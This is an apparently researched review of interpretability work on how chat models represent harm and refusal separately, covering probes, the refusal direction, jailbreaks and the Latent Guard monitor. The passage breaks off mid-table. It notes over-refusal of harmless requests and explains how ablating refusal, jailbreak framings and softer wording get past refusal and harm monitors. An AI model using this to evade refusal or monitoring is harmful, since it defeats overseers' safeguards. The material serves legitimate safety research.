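# Subthreshold harm activation: when a language model represents a request as harmful but still complies

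## How harm and refusal are read from a model's activations

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the models sometimes comply. In some of these cases, the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, still represent the request as harmful. "Subthreshold harm activation" is a descriptive label for these cases; most papers use the terms "dissociation" or "decoupling" of harmfulness and refusal. A refusal rate doesn't distinguish a model that failed to represent the harm from one that represented it and complied anyway, and the two faults need different fixes.

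Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, and trained it further on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. When asked for the most effective tools for scraping email addresses, the resulting model complied and began a numbered list. The researchers used probes, small classifiers trained on activations, to score how harmful the model represented the request to be. On their scale, 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones. The score fell from 0.90 at the end of the request to 0.01 a few tokens later, just before the first word of the answer.

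For other requests to the same model, the score just before the reply matched the model's behavior less closely. The model answered a question about robbing a bank with a plan for the heist, although the score fell only by about half, from 1.02 in the original model to 0.52. It declined a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home, with a warning, even though the score fell to 0.30. The score just before the reply therefore tracks an inclination to refuse, but a low value does not guarantee that the model will answer.

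### Two places to read

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and every layer of the network adds its output to that vector. This running sum is the residual stream. For the token at position $i$, layer $l$ does two things in turn:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

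The attention step uses the vectors of the current token and all earlier ones, while the MLP, a small feed-forward network, uses only the current token's vector. Information therefore moves between tokens only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones.

Before a chat model processes a user's request, software wraps it in a chat template, which adds a marker before the request to open the user's turn and markers after it to close that turn and open the assistant's. Most of the research examines the residual stream at two positions. The request's last token is the first position at which the model has processed the whole request. The template's last token, which is a newline in Llama's template, is where the model computes the first word of its reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) call these positions $t_{\text{inst}}$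 and $t_{\text{post-inst}}$. They chose them after Zhao and colleagues had noticed that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing.

### The refusal direction

The standard method for finding refusal inside a model is older than that pair of positions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

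$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

This difference of means is a vector that points from the typical harmless activation to the typical harmful one. They computed a candidate vector at every layer and at each template token after the request. They then used a separate validation set of 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions to choose the vector that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little.

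Removing a direction $r$ from an activation $x$ means subtracting the activation's component along it, which gives $x' = x - \hat{r}(\hat{r}\cdot x)$, where $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. Arditi and colleagues made this edit at every layer and every token. They also tried adding the direction, $x' = x + r$, at one layer and every token. They tested both edits on 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction led models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions to begin answering them, and adding it led models to refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for three benefits of yoga, answering that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

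Editing the model's weights can also make the removal permanent. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, this raised the share that Qwen 14B answered harmfully from 9.5% to 84.3%. For Llama-2 7B, the share rose from zero to only 22.6% with the model's default system prompt (instructions given before the conversation), but to 79.9% without it. The direction strongly affects refusal in every model tested, though evidently refusal doesn't always depend on it alone.

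It is much less clear what the direction represents. The subtraction contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, but a well-behaved chat model also refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues increased this overlap in their validation and test sets by dropping harmful requests that the model was likely to answer and harmless ones that it was likely to refuse. A vector computed from such a contrast could encode recognition of harm, the decision to refuse, or a blend, and the subtraction can't separate them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger". Gemma's remark about yoga is weak evidence for this, since a model that has already begun a sentence with "I am unable" has to finish it with some reason.

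Matching harmful and harmless requests more closely does not separate harm from refusal. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), for example, pairs a request for help embezzling from an employer with one for help handling the employer's funds honestly. The topic is nearly the same, but the harmful request is still the one the model should refuse. Separating them requires mistakes, where the model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, sort requests into four pools by whether they are harmful and whether the model refuses them. Comparing the two harmful pools holds harmfulness roughly constant while the behaviour varies, but a well-trained model provides few examples of harmful requests that it answered.

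The same paper computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Even so, adding any of them raised refusals in much the same way, on both harmful and harmless requests. "The refusal direction" is therefore best understood as any one of several directions in a model that can be used to raise refusals.

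A harm direction comes from the same subtraction. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compute both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, taking the harm direction at the request's last token and the refusal direction at the template's last token. Because the two calculations differ only in token position, labeling one direction "harm" and the other "refusal" requires other evidence. This comes chiefly from steering, in which researchers add each direction to a running model's activations and observe what happens.

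### From a direction to a reading

Projecting an activation $x$ onto a direction $\hat{r}$ gives a score, $s = \hat{r}\cdot x$, that measures how far the activation extends along that direction. The calculation multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The score along the harm direction is the harm reading, and the score along the refusal direction is the refusal reading.

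The angle between the harm and refusal directions determines how much a component along one adds to the reading along the other. In an invented example, an activation lies 5 units along the harm direction and has no other component, and the model refuses whenever the refusal reading exceeds 3. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.8, the refusal reading is 5 × 0.8 = 4 and the model refuses. If the cosine is 0.1, the refusal reading is 0.5 and the model complies, although the harm reading is still 5.

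The measured cosine between the harm and refusal directions depends on the layer and on how researchers extract the directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found the two most closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) compared a harm direction extracted from all the prompt's tokens with a refusal direction built using Arditi's method, in four small instruction-tuned models. The average angle was about 73°, a cosine of roughly 0.3. In the invented example, that cosine would give a refusal reading of 1.5, half the threshold.

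The refusal direction still carried information about harm in those models. Each direction separated harmful from harmless requests well when Llorente-Saguer applied it to the activations used to derive the other. A reading that is small in absolute units can still be informative if requests of the same kind differ even less along that direction. Activations also have many components besides the harm one, and any of them can raise or lower the refusal reading.

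The arithmetic assumes that both readings come from one vector, but researchers usually read harm at the request's last token and refusal at the template's last token. Harm represented at the first position can affect the refusal reading at the second only if attention carries the information across. An attention head, one of the parallel units that make up the attention step, multiplies the information it carries by a learned matrix, which can turn one direction into another. Harm at the first position could therefore drive refusal at the second even if the cosine between the two directions is zero. If no head carries the information across, the harm representation can't affect the refusal reading, even with a cosine of 0.8.

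Arditi and colleagues observed part of this transfer in Qwen 1.8B. They found that the eight attention heads that write most strongly to the refusal direction at the template's last token normally attend to the request. When they appended an adversarial suffix, which is text optimised to defeat refusal, the heads attended to the suffix instead and the refusal reading dropped to about the level of harmless requests. They tested one suffix in one small model, so the result shows one way the transfer can fail but not how often it fails.

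### Probes and their thresholds

Many studies replace the simple projection with a trained probe. The usual kind is logistic regression, which computes

$$p(\text{harmful}) = \sigma(w\cdot x + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until $p$ is high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones. Cao and colleagues fitted such a probe for each layer and each of the two positions, on 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests, and tested it on 288 further requests of each kind. They then froze the probes and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned models. A probe fitted afresh to each model would show only that the information was present somewhere; a frozen probe tests whether it is still where it used to be.

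Logistic regression uses whatever separates its two training sets, including incidental differences in the text. Llorente-Saguer had to strip the final punctuation from every prompt, because the harmful requests in one popular collection all end in a full stop and the harmless ones from Alpaca mostly don't. Papers also read activations at different token positions, so two papers can both report a "harm representation" but have measured different things. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trains a harm probe at the last token of the whole prompt, where Cao's harm score collapsed in the email-address example.

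The most common measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay at 1 even if every harmful request's score fell most of the way towards the harmless scores, as long as none fell below them.

Sensitivity, written $d'$, registers such a slide. For probe scores it is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by their typical spread. The same quantity can describe behaviour, where there are no scores to average, only refusals and answers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for human observers, supplies the formulas. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and $z$ the function that converts a share into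 a position on the standard bell curve. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The criterion $c$ is the threshold for refusing, measured from the midpoint between the two groups. In the general definition in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a positive $c$ means that an observer is biased against reporting a signal, which here means that a model is biased against refusing. A refusal rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make $z$ infinite, so *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), which applies the formulas to text models, first adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the total number of cases.

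Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached an empty white picture to requests that had nothing to do with images. With text alone, the small model Qwen3-VL-2B refused 90.1% of harmful requests and 40.0% of harmless ones that merely sound risky, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.5 and a $c$ of about −0.5. With the blank picture, it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, which gives a $d'$ of about 1.2 and a $c$ of about −1.2. The picture made the model slightly worse at telling the two kinds of request apart and more likely to refuse both. Measuring only refusals of harmful requests would have made the model seem safer with the picture.

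Researchers must choose a threshold at which a probe flags a request, and they often do so by fixing the false alarm rate. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sets each detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real conversations. Testing at such a strict limit reveals weaknesses that are not apparent from AUROC. Two of Llorente-Saguer's methods had average AUROCs of 0.975 and 0.982, but at a 1% false alarm rate they caught 71% and 80% of harmful requests, respectively. A safety classifier with nine billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 and caught 30%.

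### Two meanings of "subthreshold"

If the harm and refusal readings each have their own threshold, "subthreshold" can describe two situations. In one, the harm reading is above its threshold but the refusal reading is below its own. This happens with the request for email-scraping tools. Its harm reading is nearly as high as the average harmful request's when the model finishes reading it, but its refusal reading is indistinguishable from the average harmless request's when the model starts to reply. A detector that read harm at the request's last token would have flagged it.

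In the other situation, the harm reading is above the normal level for harmless requests but below the threshold. Karne measured this in Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, using harmful requests in blunter and softer wordings. The unit was the standard deviation of readings among harmless prompts. Requests that the model refused averaged between +3.1 and +4.9, while those it answered averaged between +1.2 and +1.5, below the +2.1 threshold that gives 1% false alarms. The answered requests also had low refusal readings. A detector based on the harm direction misses most of the requests that the model fails to refuse in this situation.

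This second sense depends heavily on where the researcher sets the threshold. If Karne had accepted false alarms on 10% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, the threshold would have dropped to +1.1, just under the average for the answered requests. The 1% rule doesn't correspond to anything in the model, and a request below the threshold it sets could in principle still carry enough harm signal to trigger a refusal if the later layers were sensitive enough.

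Researchers offer four explanations for why a model complies with a request it represents as harmful. Zhao and colleagues argue that harm and refusal are separate signals, so a manipulated prompt or further training can suppress refusal and leave the recognition of harm largely intact. Karne argues that the harm signal is present but too weak, because softer wording lowers it even when the aim of the request stays the same. Kwon argues that the failure comes after the model has read the request. If an attacker starts the model's reply with "Sure, here is", the harm reading on the prompt cannot change, but refusal breaks down early in the reply. The sceptical explanation is that the probes detect wording rather than the model's judgement. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) supports this with the finding that a classifier trained on sentence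 embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text, matches the harm readings that are independent of the model's decision.

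## First view: harm and refusal are separate signals

On this view, a chat model represents how harmful a request is and separately computes whether to refuse. The harm representation normally drives the refusal, but this link can fail, and the model then answers a request it still represents as clearly harmful. Zhao and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in July 2025. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that, if they are right, the remedy is to repair the step that uses the harm representation rather than to add more safety data.

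### Four groups of requests

Zhao and colleagues sorted requests by whether they were harmful and whether a model refused them, as Joad and colleagues later did. This gave four groups: harmful requests that the model refused, harmless ones that it answered, harmful ones that it answered, and harmless ones that it refused. The model behaved correctly in the first two groups and made mistakes in the last two. None of the requests used jailbreak wording.

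For each layer, they averaged the activations of the two correct groups and measured which average each mistake lay closer to. With cosine similarity as the measure, the score of a request $x$ at layer $l$ is

$$s^{(l)}(x) = \cos\big(h^{(l)}(x),\, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{refused harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^{(l)}(x),\, \mu^{(l)}_{\text{answered harmless}}\big)$$

where $h^{(l)}(x)$ is the request's activation. Only the mistakes can show whether this score reflects harm or refusal. If activations at some position reflect harm, a harmful request that the model answered should have a positive score there, and if they reflect refusal, its score should be negative. For a harmless request that the model refused, the predictions are the other way round.

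At the request's last token, harmful requests that the models answered lay closer to the refused harmful requests, and harmless requests that they refused lay closer to the answered harmless ones, as expected if that position represents harmfulness. At the template's last token, the answered harmful requests lay closer to the answered harmless ones, and the refused harmless requests lay closer to the refused harmful ones. Zhao and colleagues also examined the remaining template tokens and the three tokens before them. The request's last token was the only position where both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

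The final token of a request is a narrow place to look for a general concept, and it varies from request to request. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that this token largely explained the harm readings in 71 of 75 pretraining runs. Comparing only requests with the same ending removes this effect. Models trained on the same data still ranked those requests similarly, with a corrected correlation of 0.74, so the ending does not account for all of the harm reading.

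Zhao and colleagues raise an objection to their own reading of the template's last token. The model might represent harm there too, and answer a harmful request because by that point it has misjudged the request as harmless. The clusters would look the same in either case, so Zhao and colleagues rely on steering experiments to rule this out.

The groups at the request's last token have a different problem. Zhao and colleagues sorted those requests by how the model behaved when the template tokens after the request were removed. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated this step on 18 models in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* and found that removing the tokens mostly made the replies incoherent. Refusals fell without a rise in compliance. In Llama-3-8B, the group of "accepted" harmful requests grew from 39 to 226. At least 187 of the 226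 must be requests the model refuses when its template is intact, so their activations resemble those of other refused requests, as expected.

Mishra and colleagues also ran a test that avoids this problem, and the result largely favours Zhao's account. They recorded how 15 models responded to 1,048 requests with the full template in place. For each pair of models, A and B, they took the requests that one refused and the other answered, and computed how well each model's score ranked its own refusals above its own answers. With $\pi_{AB}$ as the AUROC for model A on these requests and $\pi_{BA}$ as the AUROC for model B, their statistic is

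$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

The statistic would be 0 if both models' scores reflected only a shared property of the request, because any score that ranked A's refusals well would rank B's equally badly. It would be positive if each score followed its own model's decision. For comparison, the probability that a model's reply opens with a refusal phrase gives 0.45.

The score that Zhao and colleagues use gave 0.04 at the request's last token and 0.23 at the template's last token. Even at the template's last token, the score was linked to the model's own decision only from about 40–50% of the way through the layers. The separation was least clear for harmless requests. In six of the 15 models, the score at the request's last token still distinguished the harmless requests that the model itself refused, even after Mishra and colleagues had controlled for how often other models refused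 them. Overall, the activations at the end of the request contain little information about what that particular model will do. Separate signals would produce this result, but so would a score that reflected only the request's wording.

### Jailbroken prompts

Zhao and colleagues next used the two positions to study jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal. They call the score at the request's last token the model's "belief" about harmfulness and the score at the template's last token its "belief" about refusal. "Belief" here means only which cluster an activation falls in.

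The jailbreaks tested were adversarial suffixes, persuasive rewording and prompt templates that wrap a harmful request in other text. Jailbroken prompts had negative refusal scores overall, so at the chat template's last token they resembled requests that the model answers. Some of these prompts still had high harm scores. If the model had failed to represent the harm, both scores would have been low.

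Zhao and colleagues told a conference audience that models identify the jailbroken prompts as harmful and decide not to refuse, but in their abstract they limit the claim to "certain jailbreak methods". Karne points out that persuasive rewording could lower the harm reading in Zhao's own experiments. The separate-signals account therefore fits some jailbreaks better than others, and it is doubtful for persuasion.

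*SafeDepth* (2026) counts such failures. Its harm score separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.946 at layer 16. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts (31%), the model gave a harmful answer even though its activations at layer 20 already marked the prompt as harmful (a positive "danger margin").

### Steering and the reply-inversion task

Clusters show only correlation, so Zhao and colleagues tested what the harm and refusal directions do by adding each to the activations of harmless requests in Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Adding either direction made the models refuse.

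The separate-signals view predicts this, since raising the harm representation should lead to refusal. But two noisy estimates of a single direction would have the same effect. That is unlikely in Llama 2, where the cosine between the directions was only about 0.1. Two random directions in the smallest Llama 2's 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so the two directions overlap slightly, but far too little to be copies of each other. We still can't tell from their geometry what either one represents.

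Zhao and colleagues designed the reply-inversion task to separate the harm signal from the refusal signal. The prompt states what the user wants to do, asks whether this could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Models ordinarily refuse harmful requests and agree to harmless ones. The task reverses these replies, so the correct answer to a harmful request is a word of agreement. A direction that represents harm should therefore push the model towards "Certainly", while one that promotes refusal should push it towards "No".

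The examples on their slides show the pattern:

| What the user wants to make | Answer without steering | Answer after steering along the harm direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| A bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

Adding the harm direction to the cake request changed the model's answer from "No" to the one that is correct for a harmful request. This is strong evidence that harm and refusal are separate signals, because a direction that only produced refusals would have reinforced "No".

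The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding it leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because the answer about a harmless request generally stays "No". But a refusal direction would also promote the word "No", so the answer in the cake example would be the same whether or not the judgement had changed. The bomb example is more informative, because the refusal direction turns "Certainly" into "No", which denies that a bomb could cause harm. It is more plausible that the direction promotes words of refusal regardless of the question than that it makes bombs seem harmless. This supports Zhao's description of the refusal direction as shallow, but it also means that the model's stated answer is no longer reliable evidence of its judgement once that direction is added.

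A reader on LessWrong, a forum where Zhao had posted a summary, raised a related objection. The experiment counted "No" as a refusal, but the reader argued that "No" is an answer to the question and that a real refusal would be declining to respond. On this view, if the refusal direction mostly produced "No", it had failed to cause a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal at all.

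Zhao confirmed that the refusal rate in this task was the rate of "No" answers. The prompt offered only two answers so that the two directions would have opposite effects. He explained that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name. Adding the direction makes the model produce refusal words, but whether these amount to declining depends on the context. Without the prescribed answers, he said, the model might sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer something like "No". The objection narrows what "refusal" means in this experiment but does not affect the finding that the harm direction pushes the answer the opposite way.

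A later paper, *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026), applies the same task to individual attention heads to distinguish those that contribute to judging harm from those that contribute to refusing.

How closely refusal follows harm recognition seems to depend on the model. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) describes steering three models along a harm-recognition direction while they responded to ambiguous prompts. Llama 3.1 interpreted the prompts in a harmful sense 42.0% of the time but rarely refused. In 90.5% of cases, it wrote about the harmful subject and attached warnings. Qwen2.5 and Mistral chose the harmful interpretation more than 74% of the time and refused in over 93% of those cases. The harm and refusal signals may be separate in all three models, but in Qwen2.5 and Mistral a stronger harm signal led almost automatically to refusal.

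*SafeDepth* adds an experiment in which researchers copied a harm signal (one activation, at the last input token and layer 16) from a harmful request into the model's run on a benign one. This made the model open with a preface that sounded like a refusal, but it still continued with the task, discussing how developers can repair vulnerabilities.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning the weights behind harmful output left models able to refuse harmful requests, explain why they were harmful and detect harm. Impairing refusal left the ability to produce harmful output intact. The separation was imperfect, since the pruned models also refused some prompts that only asked them to explain or detect harm. These experiments separate refusing from producing harmful text, so they only indirectly support a separation between refusal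 and the model's representation of a request as harmful.

### Risk categories and harmful fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues found that harm directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. A model might therefore represent fraud and violence differently but use much the same mechanism to refuse both.

They suggest this could help explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model to accept unsafe content in one area makes it behave unsafely in others. If the training mainly changes a refusal mechanism that all categories share, its effects would spread to other categories even though their harm representations had not changed. They did not test this hypothesis and leave it for future work. Refusal is also less uniform than the idea of a single shared mechanism implies. The directions that Joad and colleagues computed for different kinds of refusal were only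 partly aligned, and *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) splits the refusal direction of Gemma-2-9B into parts that align with particular categories.

Fine-tuning also tests the separate-signals view directly. Zhao and colleagues reversed models' refusals by training them on examples of accepting harmful instructions. They report that this training had "minimal impact" on the models' harm scores.

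This avoids the main weakness of the four-group comparison. It compares the same requests before and after the model stops refusing them, rather than relying on the model's rare mistakes, which may involve unusual requests. If the harm score alone determined refusal, a nearly unchanged score should have led to nearly unchanged behaviour. But the result doesn't mean that the harm representation is hard to damage. Training a model to comply rewards different replies directly, and it need not alter how the model represents the request if changing a later step is enough.

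### Latent Guard

If a model still represents harm when it complies, a detector could use that representation to catch the requests that refusal misses. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, Latent Guard, from the same comparison with group averages. In the notation that Mishra and colleagues use to reproduce it, the score of a request is

$$\Delta_{\text{LG}}(x) = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_l(x),\mu_l^{+}\big) - \cos\big(h_l(x),\mu_l^{-}\big)\Big]$$

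Here $h_l(x)$ is the activation at the request's last token after layer $l$, with $l=0$ for the input embedding, and $\mu_l^{+}$ and $\mu_l^{-}$ are its averages over harmful and harmless requests. The detector flags a request when the score is zero or higher, meaning that across the layers the request's activations are at least as similar to the harmful averages as to the harmless ones.

The score is close to the harm reading described earlier. A cosine is the product of two vectors after scaling both to length one, so the expression in brackets equals

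$$\hat{h}_l(x)\cdot\big(\hat{\mu}_l^{+}-\hat{\mu}_l^{-}\big)$$

This is a projection of the scaled activation onto the difference between the scaled averages. Latent Guard therefore has no weights to train and needs only the averages, which come from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless requests that it answered.

Those examples differ in both harm and refusal. Zhao and colleagues tried to weaken the link by also drawing harmful examples from requests the model had answered. But aligned models answer very few harmful requests of the kind used. When Mishra and colleagues reproduced the procedure, the model had refused at least 95% of the harmful examples in 14 of 15 cases. Because the examples don't separate harm from refusal, any separation has to come from reading the activations at the request's last token.

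Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content. They tested both on prompts that had jailbroken the model under test, harmful requests it had answered, and harmless requests it had refused. They describe Latent Guard as comparable to or better than Llama Guard. The largest reported gap was on persuasive prompts to Qwen2, where Latent Guard's accuracy was 75% and Llama Guard's was 17.8%.

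A detector that flagged everything would score 100% on a set of prompts that are all harmful, so it must also be tested on the harmless requests that the model had refused. Latent Guard did particularly well on these too, which a detector that copied the model's refusals could not do. It also kept working after harmful fine-tuning, as expected given that the harm scores were stable.

Later evaluations were less favourable. Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 outperformed the original Latent Guard on reworded prompts in all 15 models. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports that harm scores are more robust than refusal in some scenarios but not others.

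### Harm and refusal during the reply

Chua and colleagues extended the measurements from the prompt to the reply in July 2026. To the prompt's harm and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B, which are most distinct in the late layers, they added two more, computed from activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply:

$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{benign}}, \qquad v_{\text{ref}}^{\text{resp}} \propto \bar{h}_{\text{refusal}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}}$$

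The three averages come from harmful replies, ordinary replies to safe prompts, and refusals. Removing the refusal direction from the model while it responded to harmful prompts produced the harmful replies.

These subtractions separate harm from refusal better than the usual one. The reply's harm direction comes from comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, and the model complies in both. The reply's refusal direction comes from comparing refusal with compliance on harmful prompts, so the harmfulness of the request stays the same. If the prompt directions were mislabeled, we would have little reason to expect them to match the reply directions of the same name.

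At layer 27, the two harm directions were aligned with each other, as were the two refusal directions, and each harm direction was nearly perpendicular to each refusal direction. At layer 12, all four lay close to a single axis. Chua and colleagues found the same four-direction structure in five model families. The separation is therefore common across models, but it appears only at certain layers and is among the clearest at layer 27.

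They used this layer to compare three classes of successful jailbreak. Persona framing asks the model to play a character, semantic rewriting rephrases the request, and code obfuscation presents it as a programming task. Their readings, relative to plain harmful and harmless prompts, were as follows:

| Type of prompt | Harm reading on the prompt | Refusal reading on the prompt | Both readings during the reply |
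|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful | High | High | High |
| Harmless | Low | Low | Low |
| Persona framing | High | Low | High |
| Semantic rewriting | Low | High | High |
| Code obfuscation | Low | Low | Moderate |

Persona framing fits the separate-signals view: the model represents the request as harmful, but its refusal reading is low and it complies. With code obfuscation, the prompt looks harmless in both readings, so the model isn't complying with a request it represents as harmful.

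For semantically rewritten prompts, the harm reading was low and the refusal reading was high, but the model still complied. This doesn't fit the summary by Chua and colleagues, which states that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt. A high refusal reading at layer 27 evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal. The pattern still shows that the two readings can move independently, but it counts against the simple version of the view, in which compliance follows from a low refusal reading.

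During the reply, the harm reading rose again for all three classes, though less for code obfuscation. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while generating it, and that the refusal signal returns too late to change the reply. The reply readings are weaker evidence about the request than the prompt readings, because the harmful text the model has just written could raise the harm reading even if the model never represented the request itself as harmful. Chua and colleagues also took each class's reading at its peak token, which favours high values.

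The HARC training method teaches a model to increase its activations along the harm and refusal directions together. It moved the activations for persona-framed and rewritten prompts into the region of plain harmful prompts. The activations for code-obfuscated prompts stayed among those for harmless prompts, because they had almost no component along either direction for the training to strengthen.

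## Second view: the harm signal is present but too weak

In Chua and colleagues' tests, code-obfuscated prompts had low harm readings as well as low refusal readings. On the second view, many ordinary failures to refuse are a milder case of the same thing. The model represents some harm in the request, but the wording leaves that representation too weak to trigger a refusal. The link between the harm representation and refusal may be working normally. If so, trying to repair that link would do little good, and developers would need to make the harm representation less sensitive to wording.

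### One request in three wordings

The most detailed case for this view comes from Karne, who took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote the new versions from instructions that included a worked example about stealing from an elderly woman. In that example, the indirect version asks how a character in a story might quietly exploit an elderly neighbour's finances. The direct version asks how to take the woman's money without her noticing, and the blunt one demands a plan for robbing her and getting away with it.

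The comparison only works if all three versions ask for the same thing. Two AI judges had to agree that they did, and that each version was clearly more explicit than the last. Two people then checked 100 sets and found that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of them. They identified the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets, but matched the full intended order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% expected from guessing. These checks support the contrast between indirect wording and the other two much more strongly than the contrast between direct and blunt wording.

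Karne drew eight replies from Gemma-4-31B to each version and counted a request as answered if at least one reply complied. Gemma answered 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones. In 344 cases it refused the blunt version all eight times but answered a softer version, and in 284 of those it also refused the direct version all eight times. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, also answered more requests as the wording softened, with 27 blunt, 114 direct and 482 indirect requests answered.

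Standard benchmarks would miss most of this. Of the 647 original requests, only 14 were already indirect, and Gemma answered just 60 as originally worded.

Grammar alone may also affect whether a model refuses. In *Mood Matters* (2026), refusal rates on harmful requests were highest for commands (100%) and statements (98%), but these forms also produced the most refusals of harmless prompts (25% and 30%). Phrasing may therefore work partly by shifting the criterion, which makes a model more likely to refuse any request without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

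### What happens to the readings

To see how the softer wording affected Gemma's internal activations, Karne computed a harm direction at the request's last token and a refusal direction at the template's last token, using separate sets of example prompts. The readings below are averages, in units of the standard deviation across harmless prompts.

| Version | Gemma's response | Requests | Harm reading | Refusal reading |
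|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Refused | 307 | +3.06 | +6.27 |
| Indirect | Answered | 340 | +1.22 | +2.51 |
| Direct | Refused | 576 | +3.86 | +7.49 |
| Direct | Answered | 71 | +1.54 | +3.09 |
| Blunt | Refused | 635 | +4.90 | +8.26 |
| Blunt | Answered | 12 | +1.52 | +2.89 |
| 1% false-alarm line | | | +2.11 | +3.44 |

The requests that Gemma answered have similar harm readings in every wording. We would expect roughly this if Gemma answered any request whose reading fell below a certain level, regardless of why it was low. However, the figure for the blunt wording is based on 12 requests, and its confidence interval runs from +0.7 to +2.4.

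For any one wording, the answered and refused groups contain different requests, so the gap between them could come from what the requests are about. Comparing the same requests when refused and when answered avoids this problem. The 284 requests that Gemma refused in direct wording but answered in indirect wording lost an average of 2.35 units of harm reading and 4.95 units of refusal reading. If they started near the average for refused direct requests, they ended at about +1.5, below the false-alarm line. The 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording but answered when reworded lost 3.80 units of harm reading and 5.70 units of refusal reading.

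Unlike with persona framing, the harm and refusal readings fall together here.

Half of the indirect requests that Gemma answered still have harm readings above +1.09, a level that only one in ten harmless prompts reaches. Gemma evidently represents many of these requests as somewhat more harmful than ordinary ones, but answers them anyway.

The account has exceptions. About 80 of the 340 answered indirect requests (24%) were above the harm line, and about 100 of the 307 refused ones (34%) were below it. The refusal reading separates the two groups better, with 94% of the refused indirect requests above its line, compared with 27% of the answered ones. Something besides this harm reading must therefore help decide whether Gemma refuses. The answered requests with high harm readings could be failures of the kind that Zhao and colleagues describe, in which case each view is right about some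 of the requests.

### Why lowering the threshold does not close the gap

If the signal is only weak, the obvious remedy is a more sensitive detector. Karne tried this by moving the threshold on the harm reading and counting the indirect requests that scored above it.

| False alarms on harmless prompts | Threshold | Refused requests above it | Answered requests above it |
|---|---|---|---|
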